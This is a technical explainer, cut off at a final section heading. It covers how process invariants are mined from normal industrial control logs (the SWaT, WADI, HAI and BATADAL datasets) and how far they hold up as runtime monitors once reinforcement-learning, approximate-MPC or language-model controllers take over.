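# Process invariants mined from normal operating logs as runtime monitors for learned controllers

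## What is a process invariant, and what is a learned controller?

A process invariant is a relation between the signals of an industrial plant that should hold at every moment of normal operation. For example, when a tank's inlet valve is shut, the flow meter behind it should read zero. Engineers can write such relations by hand from a plant's design documents (design-derived invariants), or an algorithm can find them in a log of the plant running normally (mined invariants). A runtime monitor is a program that checks live readings against these relations and raises an alarm when one fails. Most people who build these monitors want to catch cyberattacks, but a stuck valve or a drifting sensor also breaks the relations. Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, criticize the field for neglecting such ordinary failures and point to the 2003 blackout that hit 50 million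 people in North America, which began with software errors rather than an attack.

Nearly all of this work assumes a controller that engineers programmed and then left unchanged. Some plants and buildings now run at least partly on a learned controller, whose rule for choosing actions came from data or from trial and error. How useful invariants remain for such a controller depends on exactly what they describe, as the example of a single water tank shows.

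### One tank

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working water-treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) runs for security research. Its first stage holds raw water in a tank. Valve MV101 lets water in, and meter FIT101 measures the inflow. Meter LIT101 measures the water level. Pump P101 sends water to the next stage, and meter FIT201 measures the outflow. The meters are sensors, which measure the state of the process, and the valve and pump are actuators, which change it.

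A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged industrial computer that sits between the sensors and the actuators. It repeatedly reads the sensors, runs a short program and sends commands to the actuators. Suppose its program opens MV101 when the level falls below 500 millimetres and closes it when the level passes 800. Opening the valve lets water in, which raises the LIT101 reading that the PLC uses to choose its next command. Engineers call this a closed control loop. A supervisory layer above the PLCs contains the operators' screens and a historian, the database that stores the readings. The log exported from the historian has one row per time step (one second in SWaT) and one column for each sensor or actuator.

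Physics ties some of those columns together. The level changes by inflow minus outflow, divided by the area of the tank. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, built a tool called GeCo that fits equations of this general shape to a log, and for the SWaT tank it produced:

LIT101(t) = 1.0 · LIT101(t−1) + 0.192 · FIT101(t−1) − 0.197 · FIT201(t−1) + 0.009

The coefficients reflect the size of the tank, although the algorithm was never given it. SWaT records flow in cubic metres per hour and level in millimetres, and an inflow of one cubic metre per hour raises the level of a tank of about 1.45 square metres by 0.192 millimetres in one second. The 0.009 at the end is probably noise.

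The monitor compares each measured level with the one the equation predicts, and the difference is the residual. If a row has a level of 600 millimetres, an inflow of 2.5 and an outflow of zero, the equation predicts a level of about 600.5 millimetres one second later. If an attacker has frozen LIT101 at 600, the residual is half a millimetre, which could pass for noise, but after a minute the residuals add up to almost 30 millimetres. GeCo therefore keeps a running, weighted total of the residuals and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

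Other invariants take the form of an if-then rule. Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, use the same tank and derive from its design that the inlet valve should be open when the level is low:

LIT101 = Low ⇒ MV101 = Open

(The formula in the paper mistakenly has High where the sentence explaining it has Low.) The formal definition uses support, written σ(X), which is the fraction of log entries in which the conditions X all occur. X ⇒ Y is an invariant rule if σ(X and Y) / σ(X) = 1. If the level is low in 20,000 log entries, the valve must be open in all 20,000 for the rule to hold. The definition also assumes that the log contains no attacks or faults.

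Mining appeals to plant owners because deriving rules from a plant's design is laborious. Wolsing and colleagues recall that experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board spent months trying to derive a model of SWaT and failed. SUTD now publishes sets of rules for the plant derived from both design and data, with up to seven conditions in the if-part per rule.

### Two other things called invariants

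Programmers also use "invariant" for a condition on a program's variables that holds every time execution reaches a certain line. In a loop that adds up a list, for example, the running total always equals the sum of the items read so far. The code on the PLC has invariants of this kind, and they can all hold while an attacker makes the tank overflow by falsifying the reading of LIT101. A process invariant describes the water and the devices, so it can fail even when the code runs correctly.

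Control theorists use "invariant" in a different sense. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines a forward invariant set as a region S of states such that, under a given controller, every trajectory that begins in S stays in S for all future time. For the tank, S might be all levels between 400 and 900 millimetres. Proving this guarantee requires a model of the plant. A process invariant constrains only one row of the log, or two neighbouring rows.

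A plant can satisfy a process invariant without staying inside an invariant set, and vice versa. With MV101 shut and P101 running, the tank drains until it is dry, yet the level equation holds in every second. A plant can therefore satisfy every mined invariant while heading towards an unsafe state. Conversely, a tank with a slow leak may stay between 400 and 900 millimetres for weeks while the equation fails all the time. An invariant set also depends on both the plant and its controller, so the level may leave the same region under a different controller.

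### Learned controllers

A controller's policy is the rule it uses to turn readings into commands. The policy of the PLC above fits on two lines, and an engineer can read it. A learned controller's policy is usually a neural network with thousands of parameters or more, whose values no engineer chose individually.

Reinforcement learning is the best-known way to get such a policy. The designer writes a reward, a number that scores each step. The training procedure then tries actions, observes the results and adjusts the parameters to raise the expected sum of rewards, Σ γᵏ r(xₖ, uₖ), where xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ is the action, r is the reward and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. For the tank, the reward might subtract points for distance from a target level and for every pump start. The trained policy need not contain the figure of 500 millimetres anywhere.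 If it does open the valve at some regular level, that level is a by-product of the reward and the training conditions. Schoellig and colleagues note that common model-free methods, which never build a model of the plant, need a lot of data and provide no safety guarantee of their own.

A second route starts from a controller that already works but is too slow. Model predictive control (MPC) solves an optimisation problem at every time step. It simulates the next stretch of time, finds the best sequence of commands and applies the first one. Approximate MPC trains a neural network to imitate the optimiser's solutions. *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) describes a small balancing robot whose developers computed 3.5 million optimal solutions in advance and fitted a network to them. The network runs on the robot in under 300 microseconds, whereas the optimiser takes several hundred milliseconds on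 a desktop processor. Uses on real hardware are still few, according to Schoellig and colleagues, but they include production-grade control units for cars. Engineers also tend to retune the optimiser once the machine is running, and each retuning normally requires a new dataset and a new network. *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (Hose, Brunzema and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove that need, but the policy still changes after deployment.

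The newest kind is an agent built on a language model. It receives sensor readings as text or images and replies with either a direct command or a target for ordinary control loops to track. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), one agent proposes power levels for two heaters on a laboratory rig, a second checks whether the proposal would bring the average temperature closer to its target, and a third requests a revision if it would not. In *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents write, test and install the control program for a sorting station with a robot arm and a conveyor, and the program then runs without calling the model. This is a borderline case because the program is as fixed while it runs as one installed by a human engineer, but the agents can replace it when the task changes.

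### Where learned controllers already run

The learned controller with the longest industrial record operates two valves on a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Conventional control had never worked on these valves, and operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes. A reinforcement-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa took them over for 35 days in early 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced jointly with ENEOS Materials that the plant had formally adopted the controller after a trial of almost a year, and that steam use was 40 per cent lower than under manual control. A manager at ENEOS Materials has since said that it has been in routine use for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced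 with Yokogawa's support. The controller learned on a simulator, and then operators spent six months reviewing its suggestions and typing in the ones they accepted. It still works inside rule-based limits, and the plant's older alarms and interlocks remain active.

How often that controller has changed is less clear. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's case history, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes a new version that started work in April 2022, after a shutdown, and another that staff were building at the time of the interview. The upgrade may not have been necessary, but the new version is still a different policy controlling the same two valves.

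Cooling is the other area with real deployments. Google first used a system that recommended settings to its staff, then one that controlled data-centre cooling directly (DeepMind, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). At Meta, a learned policy sets the target for supply airflow, which the building management system typically used to calculate from a few inputs such as server load, cold-aisle temperature and a pressure difference (Meta, *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024). The pilot began in 2021 and cut supply-fan energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average. By August 2026 Meta had extended the approach to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet (Meta, *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained*, 2026). Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained a policy purely on past operating data and let it run the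 cooling units of a production data centre in experiments totalling 2,000 hours (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They measured energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent and no violation of a safety or operating limit.

According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), the savings figures are not always comparable from one site to another, but they hardly matter for monitoring. The important points are that these controllers act on real equipment, for years in two of the cases, and that at Meta the learned part chooses only a target, which conventional equipment carries out.

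Language-model agents are far behind. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, one of the few trials of its kind, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) had a generative model choose temperature targets in a working office and reported energy savings of up to 48 per cent. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published up to March 2026. Four had pilot-level evidence, and none reported sustained operation.

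### The data, and how to score a monitor

Research on mined invariants relies on four public datasets. SWaT comes from the plant with the tank. Its best-known release has seven days of normal operation followed by four days with staged attacks, and SUTD's *Datasets* page lists twelve numbered releases between December 2015 and March 2026. WADI comes from a water-distribution testbed at the same university, with more sensors and more varied water flow, and was released in 2017, 2019 and 2023. HAI, from South Korea, connects a boiler, a turbine and a water-treatment rig to a power-generation simulator, so it covers heat and rotation as well as water. BATADAL came from an attack-detection competition and consists of hourly readings from a simulated town water network. All four datasets record plants run by programmed controllers, not learned ones.

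Two rates describe how well a monitor does on such data. The true positive rate is the fraction of anomalous data points that it flags, and the false positive rate is the fraction of normal data points that it flags. For example, if an attacker falsifies LIT101 for ten minutes in one day of SWaT tank data, 600 of the day's 86,400 rows are anomalous. A monitor that flags 450 of those 600 rows has a true positive rate of 75 per cent. If it also flags 858 of the other 85,800, its false positive rate is 1 per cent, which amounts to more than 14 minutes of false alarms every day. If the flagged seconds are scattered, the operator may face hundreds of separate alarms.

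Both rates assume that future data will resemble the log. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a monitor and the data it is applied to, and it takes two forms. In covariate shift, conditions occur with new frequencies or values, but the relations between signals stay the same. For example, suppose the town downstream grows, so P101 runs through the night and the tank spends twice as long near its low mark. Rows with a low tank level, once rare, become common, but inflow minus outflow still gives the change in level and the valve still opens when it should.

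In concept drift, the relations themselves change. If the university replaced the tank with a wider one, the coefficient of 0.192 would immediately be wrong. If an engineer reprogrammed the PLC to open MV101 at 400 millimetres instead of 500, the level equation would be as accurate as before, but the rule would fail every time the level fell from 500 to 400, even though nothing was wrong in the plant.

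A learned controller can make the same sort of change without anyone editing code. Suppose reinforcement learning replaced the program on MV101, and the new policy let the tank run lower before refilling it, to save valve movements. The equation would still hold, however good or bad the policy was. The rule would raise an alarm at every refill, even if the policy was an improvement. Human operators reacted in a similar way at Yokkaichi. During the 35-day run, they phoned their manager several times to ask if they should stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The run finished without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. The operators had learned what was normal from their own way of running the column, much as an invariant is mined from a log made under one particular controller. This raises the question of whether invariants mined under one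 controller can be used to assess another.

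## How are invariants mined from a log of normal operation?

Mining methods all generate candidate relations, test them against the log and keep the ones that pass. They differ in where the candidates come from and how strict the test is. Whether a mined invariant is useful under a different controller depends on what kind of relation it is, which depends on how it was mined.

Invariant mining comes from software, where a tool called Daikon, first presented in 1999, runs a program, records the values of its variables and reports properties that held throughout the run. *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) reports that Daikon rediscovered the known invariants of small test programs. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a later version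 that checks 75 templates, such as "x is constant", "x lies between a and b" and "y = ax + b". Daikon also reads spreadsheets, so in principle it could read data exported from a plant historian. But noise in a flow meter's readings would soon violate an exact equation, so methods for industrial plants need to tolerate noise.

### Mining rules

The method of Feng and colleagues first turns each row of the log into a list of the conditions that are true in that row. This is easy for an actuator such as pump P101, whose two states give two conditions, P101 = On and P101 = Off. It is harder for sensors, because a level of exactly 612.4 millimetres may never occur twice. The method derives conditions from sensor readings in two ways.

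One way uses the change in a reading from each second to the next, Δx = x(t+1) − x(t). It assumes that the plant is always in one of K hidden control states, and that each state moves the sensor at its own typical rate, plus some noise:

Δx = μₖ + εₖ, with εₖ ~ N(0, σₖ²)

With flows of 2.5 cubic metres per hour, the level in the SWaT tank rises by about 0.48 millimetres a second when only the valve is open, falls by about 0.49 when only the pump is running, and hardly moves when both are on or both are off. A histogram of the changes would therefore have three humps, more or less blurred by noise. A Gaussian mixture model describes such a histogram as a weighted sum of K bell curves. The expectation-maximisation algorithm fits the curves by repeatedly calculating how likely each data point is to belong to each curve, then using those probabilities to recalculate each curve's mean, width and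 weight.

Nobody tells the algorithm how many curves to use. It fits mixtures with one curve, two curves and so on up to a limit, and keeps the mixture with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 log L + κ log n

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture, κ is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. Extra curves improve the fit, which lowers the first term, but each one adds three parameters. With five days of one-second data, log n is about 13, so another curve is worth adding only if it lowers the first term by more than about 39. Each curve in the selected mixture becomes a condition, which is true in the rows where that curve is the most likely source of the change. SWaT's 24 continuous sensors produced 77 conditions of this type, or about three per sensor.

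One more condition covers changes that fit none of the curves, and it should become true only once the monitor is running. The formula printed for it can't work, because it requires a point's membership probability for every curve to be lower than it ever was in training. These probabilities always add up to one, so they can't all fall together. The actual code presumably compares the heights of the curves instead.

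The other way to get conditions uses the moments when an actuator switches. Controllers usually switch an actuator when a reading reaches some critical value, so the readings at those moments should be close to that value. For each type of switch, such as MV101 going from closed to open, the method collects the rows where it happens and fits a linear regression to predict each sensor from all the others. The regression has an L1 penalty, which adds λ Σ|αⱼ| to the squared error and pushes the coefficients of irrelevant sensors to exactly zero. If the prediction is within a small margin ε in all of these rows, the method has found a trigger. For MV101, all the other sensors should drop out and leave only a constant, because LIT101 is about 500 whenever the valve opens. This gives two conditions, LIT101 < 500 − ε and LIT101 > 500 + ε. If a controller acts on a combination of two tank levels,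 the regression keeps both.

Cut points found this way can be better than the ones engineers write down. For a tank in the WADI testbed, the engineers' rule was that a certain valve should be off when the level reading is below 60. Noise near that boundary caused 55 false positives. The mined rule had a cut point of 59.04 and caused none.

However, the regression is linear, and Feng and colleagues found several switches for which it produced no condition, mainly because the triggers were nonlinear. Their plants ran on PLC programs, which are mostly simple. A neural-network policy can make a valve's switching point depend on many readings at once, so the regression would probably fail much more often with a learned controller. This is a guess based on how the method works, since they did not test it on a learned controller.

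Each row of the log is now a set of true conditions, which data miners call items. Mining invariants is then the same problem as finding rules of the form "customers who buy X also buy Y" in supermarket baskets. The algorithm looks for sets of items that often occur together and splits each set into an if-part X and a then-part Y. It keeps the split as a rule only if the confidence, σ(X and Y) / σ(X), is exactly 1, so a single row in five days of data that satisfies X but not Y eliminates the rule.

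The sets also have to occur often enough. A fixed cut-off would be unfair to rare states, because a pump that runs 5 per cent of the time can't be part of any set with a support above 0.05. The threshold for a set Z therefore depends on the rarest item in it:

σ(Z) > max( γ · min(σ(i₁), σ(i₂), …, σ(iₙ)), θ )

A set's support cannot exceed that of its rarest item. The set must have more than a fraction γ of that maximum, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the other items must all be present in more than 90 per cent of the rows that contain the rarest one. The parameter θ, which must be smaller than γ, sets an absolute minimum support to exclude items that rarely occur.

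Finally, the set has to be closed, which means that adding any other item would lower its support. Suppose that whenever the level is low, the valve is open and FIT101 shows a flow. The sets {low, open} and {low, open, flow} then occur in the same rows, and only the larger one is closed. Its rule, "low ⇒ open and flow", makes "low ⇒ open" redundant. Most algorithms for finding closed sets rely on every part of a frequent set also being frequent. This no longer holds when the threshold varies from set to set, so Feng and colleagues use CFP-growth++, which handles varying thresholds, and then filter its output for closed sets.

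### A log of ten rows

The following log of the SWaT tank is invented, with rows about three and a half minutes apart. The PLC switches MV101 at 500 and 800 millimetres as before, and P101 runs when the next stage needs water. "Low" means a level below 500 millimetres.

| Row | LIT101 (mm) | Low? | MV101 | P101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590 | no | closed | on |
| 2 | 490 | yes | open | on |
| 3 | 490 | yes | open | on |
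| 4 | 490 | yes | open | off |
| 5 | 590 | no | open | off |
| 6 | 690 | no | open | off |
| 7 | 790 | no | open | off |
| 8 | 890 | no | closed | on |
| 9 | 790 | no | closed | on |
| 10 | 690 | no | closed | on |

The rule LIT101 = Low ⇒ MV101 = Open meets the mining criteria. The level is low in three of the ten rows, so σ(low) = 0.3. The valve is open in all three, so σ(low and open) is also 0.3 and the confidence is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. With γ = 0.5 and θ = 0.2, the support of 0.3 exceeds the required max(0.5 × 0.3, 0.2) = 0.2. The set {low, open} is also closed, because the pump is on in two of the three rows and off in the other.

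The rule MV101 = Open ⇒ P101 = Off has a confidence of 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, because the valve is open in six rows and the pump is off in only four of them. Rows 2 and 3 break the rule, so the algorithm rejects it.

The reverse rule, P101 = Off ⇒ MV101 = Open, is kept. The pump is off in rows 4 to 7 and the valve is open in all of them, so the confidence is 1, and the support of 0.4 is high enough. But nothing in the PLC program enforces the rule. In this log, the pump never stopped while the valve was closed. The first time the next stage has enough water and the tank is nearly full, the pump will stop with the valve closed and the monitor will raise a false alarm. The relation is regime-bound, meaning that it held only because the log covered a limited range of conditions.

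### Tuning the rule miner

Every surviving rule fits the log it was mined from perfectly, so that log can't expose such flukes. A second stretch of normal data can expose some of them. Feng and colleagues mined rules from the first five normal days of SWaT and tested them on the remaining two. For WADI they mined twelve days and tested on two. Any alarm on the test days is false by definition, so the fraction of rows that trigger one estimates the false positive rate. They tried nine values of γ from 0.1 to 0.9 and seven values of θ from 0.01 to 0.64, then chose the pair that gave the most rules while keeping the estimated false positive rate under a limit and the checking time under one second per row.

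| Log | Error limit | γ | θ | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 5,805 |
| SWaT | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 17,737 |
| WADI | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 3,259 |
| WADI | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 45,847 |

The high values of θ that reduce alarms also exclude useful rules. At 0.32, no rule can contain a condition that holds in less than 32 per cent of the rows, so even the correct rule from the toy log, with its support of 0.3, would be lost. The monitor would have no rules about anything the plant does only occasionally, such as washing out a filter.

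Tuning also can't catch a coincidence that appears in both the mining data and the validation data. If the next stage never had enough water during the seven days, the rule about the stopped pump would hold in both sets and pass validation.

### Mining equations

GeCo, the tool by Wolsing and colleagues, has no need for true-or-false conditions. It predicts each signal's next value from its present value and a few other signals:

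x̂(t) = a · x(t−1) + B(u(t−1))

The coefficient a describes what the signal does when nothing acts on it. A tank without any flow keeps its level, so a is 1, while a hot tank cools down, so a is below 1. B stands for the effect of the other signals u, and GeCo has two templates for it:

additive: B = b₀ + b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + …

multiplicative: B = b₀ + (b₁u₁) · (b₂u₂) · …

For each signal, GeCo tries both templates with every combination of up to three signals. It fits a and the b's by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and measured values. Then it keeps the combination with the lowest average squared error. SWaT's log has 48 usable signals, so there are 2 × 48 × (1 + 48 + 1,128 + 17,296), or about 1.77 million, fits. At roughly four seconds each, they took 15 hours on 128 processor threads. WADI's 122 signals required 74 million fits,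 which took 47 days.

When allowed two signals, GeCo chose the additive template with the two flow meters for the tank. This gave the level equation quoted earlier, with coefficients of 0.192 for the inflow and −0.197 for the outflow. An engineer would have picked the same meters, but GeCo had no diagram of the plant and found them by a brute-force search of the 1,128 possible pairs.

The search can only find what the templates can express. In the HAI testbed, one tank receives warm water, and its temperature depends on how much warm water arrives compared with how much is already there. Neither template contains a ratio like this. When Wolsing and colleagues added one for mixing two fluids, GeCo picked the right sensors and produced:

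next T = T + 0.00217 · [9.70 F / (22.6 L + 9.70 F)] · (T_in − T)

where T is the temperature in the tank, T_in the temperature of the incoming water, F its flow rate and L the tank level. Somebody had to know the physics of mixing to write the template, although not which of the 72 signals it applied to.

GeCo also doesn't require experts to sort signals into causes and effects. Any signal can appear on either side of an equation, so GeCo also fits an equation for the pump P101, whose behaviour comes from a PLC program as well as from physics.

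### From residuals to alarms

GeCo calculates its running total of residuals by CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a long-established method for spotting small changes that persist. Each signal has its own total C, which starts at zero:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + |x(t) − x̂(t)| − δ)

The term δ is the drift. It equals the mean absolute residual in the training data plus one standard deviation. Most residuals in normal operation are smaller than this, so the total keeps falling back to zero. The threshold for an alarm is:

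T = S · (highest value of C in the training data)

S is a safety margin, and Wolsing and colleagues suggest starting with about 1.5.

Suppose the residuals for LIT101 have a mean of 0.1 millimetres and a standard deviation of 0.1, so δ is 0.2, and that C never exceeded 4 in training, so T is 6. The frozen level meter from the earlier example gives a residual of about 0.5, so C grows by 0.3 every second and the alarm comes after 21 seconds. But a fault that keeps the residual at 0.15 adds nothing to C, however long it lasts, because 0.15 is less than δ.

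GeCo also caps C at T + G · δ, where G is another adjustable number, so that C falls below the threshold within about G time steps once the residuals have vanished. Without the cap, a long attack could push C so high that the alarm continued for hours after the attack ended.

GeCo fits the equations to the first 80 per cent of the normal data but calculates the drift δ and the threshold T from all of it, including the 20 per cent not used for fitting.

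This test is much less strict than the one for rules. One contrary row eliminates a rule, whereas GeCo always keeps the best equation for each signal, however bad it is. A bad equation has large residuals in training, which lead to a large drift and a high threshold, leaving the signal effectively unmonitored. Wolsing and colleagues recommend looking for signals without a suitable equation after the first round of training, and either ignoring them or adding templates. They found that false alarms often reveal such signals, but there may be no alarms if the training data already contain the large residuals.

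### What a clean log can prove

Every mined rule holds throughout the log, but this does not prove that the rule always holds. Some arithmetic shows how much weaker a claim the log supports.

Suppose a rule really fails in a fraction p of normal cases. The probability that n independent cases contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that a clean log can't exclude with 95 per cent confidence:

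p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After a million independent rows without a violation, the upper bound on a rule's failure rate would be about three in a million. At one row per second, the rule could still raise a false alarm about every four days, and a monitor may have thousands of rules.

Only rows where the if-part holds count towards n. The toy rule P101 = Off ⇒ MV101 = Open has four such rows, so the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53 per cent.

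The bigger problem is that rows are not independent. If the tank is low with its valve open, the same will almost certainly be true one second later, so the second row adds practically no evidence. It is better to count separate occasions than rows. At one row per second, a million rows cover eleven and a half days. If the tank takes five or six hours to fill and drain (a rough guess, not a figure from the SWaT log), they contain about 50 cycles. A rule about refilling could then fail in 6 per cent of cycles and still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect record, so the bound is 6 per cent per cycle, not three in a million.

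Testing more candidate rules lets more false ones survive by chance. Suppose 10,000 candidates each have a true failure rate of 5 per cent per cycle. Each would hold for 50 cycles with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7 per cent, so around 770 of these false rules would survive on average. Daikon guards against this by calculating how likely each property would be to hold by chance in random data and reporting only those for which this probability is below a user-set limit. Minimum support is a cruder safeguard because it counts rows, and a single long refill can supply thousands of them.

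This casts some doubt on a result that Feng and colleagues present as a strength. About 65 per cent of the rules they mined from SWaT connect stages of the plant that aren't neighbours, and engineers working from design documents rarely write such rules. Some of these rules must be real, because the same water passes through all the stages. Others may only reflect how the stages happened to line up during one week, and testing on held-out data from the same week would remove only some of them.

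Equations like the one for the tank are less affected by the problem because they make a prediction from the level, inflow and outflow every second, not just when a valve switches. Wolsing and colleagues found that GeCo's model of SWaT stopped changing after about three quarters of the training data. On BATADAL, GeCo's detection performance was almost as good with a tenth of the training data as with all of it. But a model that has stopped changing may still be wrong about conditions that the log doesn't contain.

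No formula covers conditions that the log doesn't contain. Ernst and colleagues give an example from software. They ran Daikon on a program that implements a stack, a data structure in which the last item in is the first out. Daikon reported that no item on the stack is ever null (empty). This was true during the test only because the test never put a null item there, though the program would have allowed it. Ernst and colleagues consider the result useful because it shows the programmer what the test left out.

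A programmer can also try to prove the property. When Ernst and colleagues combined Daikon with a checker for Java programs, over 95 per cent of the reported properties were provable. Plant engineers can seldom prove a mined rule, because they would need an accurate model of the plant, and if they had one they would have less reason to mine rules.

### Too many rules

Lowering the support threshold lets a miner find rules about rare events, but it also produces far more rules. Pump P602 in SWaT ran for only 3,164 of 410,400 seconds, or 0.77 per cent of the time. Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* that a miner needs a threshold at least this low to find any pattern that involves the pump running. They reduced 15 of the plant's signals to two values each, set the minimum support to 1/410,400, which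 is a single row, and required 100 per cent confidence. This produced 4,502,209 rules, even though 15 two-valued signals have only 32,768 possible joint states.

With a threshold of one row, the miner automatically accepts coincidences as invariants. A combination of values that occurs only once in the log predicts every other signal in that row with perfect confidence. In the toy log, the level is above 800 millimetres only in row 8, where the pump is on, so the miner would output the rule that the pump is always on when the level is above 800.

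Umer and colleagues also mined a separate set of 835,020 "attack patterns" from data recorded during attacks. Most of the plant carries on normally while an attacker interferes with one part of it, so 717,060 of these patterns were the same as rules from normal operation. They called these patterns "invalidated" invariants and discarded them, keeping the other 117,960. The 717,060 figure therefore does not measure how often mined invariants fail on new data.

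They wanted many new attacks for testing security systems, and millions of rules do little harm for that purpose. In a monitor, however, each rule adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Where to cut a signal

Rule miners also depend on discretisation, the step that turns a continuous reading into a few categories. Umer and colleagues count a flow of 0.5 or more as "flow" and anything less as "no flow". For the few seconds in which a valve is neither open nor closed, they labelled it open if its flow meter showed a flow and closed if not. A rule such as "valve open ⇒ flow" therefore holds during those seconds because of how they labelled the valve.

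In the toy log, the choice of cut point can determine whether the algorithm finds a rule. "Low" meant below 500 millimetres, the level at which the PLC acts. If the algorithm instead divided the levels into two groups of equal size, the boundary would be 640 and five rows would count as low. The valve is shut in one of them, row 1, so the confidence of LIT101 = Low ⇒ MV101 = Open would fall to 0.8. The algorithm would no longer find the rule, even though the tank and its controller had not changed.

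Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, compared three standard ways of choosing cut points on benchmark data. Quantile binning puts the same number of rows into each category, while k-means and Jenks natural breaks both group values that lie close together. With quantiles, the detector hardly ever raised an alarm, and its true positive rate rounded to 0.00. The other two methods found about 15 per cent of the anomalous points. Because it raised so few alarms, the quantile detector still had the best accuracy, at 0.77 compared with 0.68 for each of the others, and the best precision (the fraction of flagged points that are really anomalous), at 0.71 compared with 0.24 for k-means and 0.23 for Jenks.

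The detector in that experiment used process mining, which models the order in which a plant passes through its states. These numbers therefore don't apply to if-then rules, but the same difficulty arises with them. Lenz and colleagues could compare the methods only because their benchmark data included labelled attacks, and they note that no real plant would have this knowledge in advance.

Feng and colleagues find cut points at the moments when actuators switch, which avoids much of the guesswork. But the resulting conditions include the present controller's settings, so a cut point of 500 millimetres may be arbitrary under a new controller.

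### Learning from sabotaged code

A log of normal operation contains no examples of abnormal behaviour, so a miner has to estimate the limits of normal behaviour. Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2018), in *Learning from Mutants*, produced abnormal examples by damaging the control code. They used a simulator of SWaT that runs the same PLC logic as the plant but models only the flow of water.

A script generated mutants, which are copies of a PLC program with one small random change, such as replacing > with ≥ or swapping one variable for another. Of 700 mutants, 91 ran and had some effect on the water. Chen and colleagues recorded the levels of five tanks, then recorded them again a quarter of a second later. To label each pair of readings from a mutant, they ran the original program from the first reading for a quarter of a second. If the resulting levels differed from the mutant's second reading,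 they labeled the pair abnormal.

They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary between two groups of points. With a flat boundary, it classified only 63 per cent of the pairs correctly. With a curved boundary, it classified 91 per cent correctly (99.3 per cent of the normal pairs and 82.8 per cent of the abnormal ones), but an engineer can't read a curved boundary like a rule or an equation.

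To check that the boundary was an invariant, they sampled new normal runs until they had enough statistical evidence that it was right more than 91.04 per cent of the time. It passed in all five trials. This threshold is far lower than a confidence of exactly 1. A monitor that checks once a second and misclassifies 0.7 per cent of normal readings would produce about ten minutes of false alarms a day.

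The labelling matters more for learned controllers than the error rate does. A pair of readings is labelled abnormal whenever the altered program moves the water differently from the original, whether or not this does any harm. The readings from a learned controller that had found a better way to run the tanks would therefore also be labelled abnormal.

### Asking a language model for candidates

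Engineers' documents are another source of candidates. Abshari, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *INVARLLM*, gave five language models the documentation for SWaT and WADI, including diagrams and tables, and asked for equations with the coefficients left blank. One example for the familiar tank was:

rate of change of LIT101 = c₁ · FIT101 − c₂ · FIT201

Together the models proposed 80 different equations for SWaT and 74 for WADI. Language models can produce plausible but wrong equations, so Abshari and colleagues tested each proposal on the log. The test gives a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the two sides of the equation depend on each other. They divided the scores into a high group and a low group, again using k-means clustering, and discarded the equations in the low group. This left 38 equations for SWaT and 12 for WADI.

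The test can be used to improve proposals as well as reject them. In one proposal from a model, flow FIT401 depended on both FIT501 and FIT502, and the score was 0.786. Removing FIT502 raised the score to 0.966.

But k-means with two groups always produces a low group, even if every proposal is correct. One of the rejected equations for SWaT related the flow at FIT601 to whether pump P602 is running. This seems physically reasonable, yet it scored only 0.123, most likely because P602 runs for less than 1 per cent of the time and the log contained too little evidence. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably propose better equations. Even so, a test on the log could confirm only what happened while the log was being recorded.

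The monitor estimates the equations' coefficients only once it is running. It refits them in a sliding window, usually between ten minutes and an hour long, and raises an alarm when the fit suddenly gets worse. Slow changes in the coefficients, such as those caused by pump wear, therefore do not trigger alarms. Abshari and colleagues report no false alarms on either plant, but they count each continuous burst of alarms as one event and treat it as correct if any part of it overlaps with an attack. The monitor flagged 4.1 per cent of the individual rows of normal data in SWaT.

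## How well do mined invariants detect trouble when the controller is fixed?

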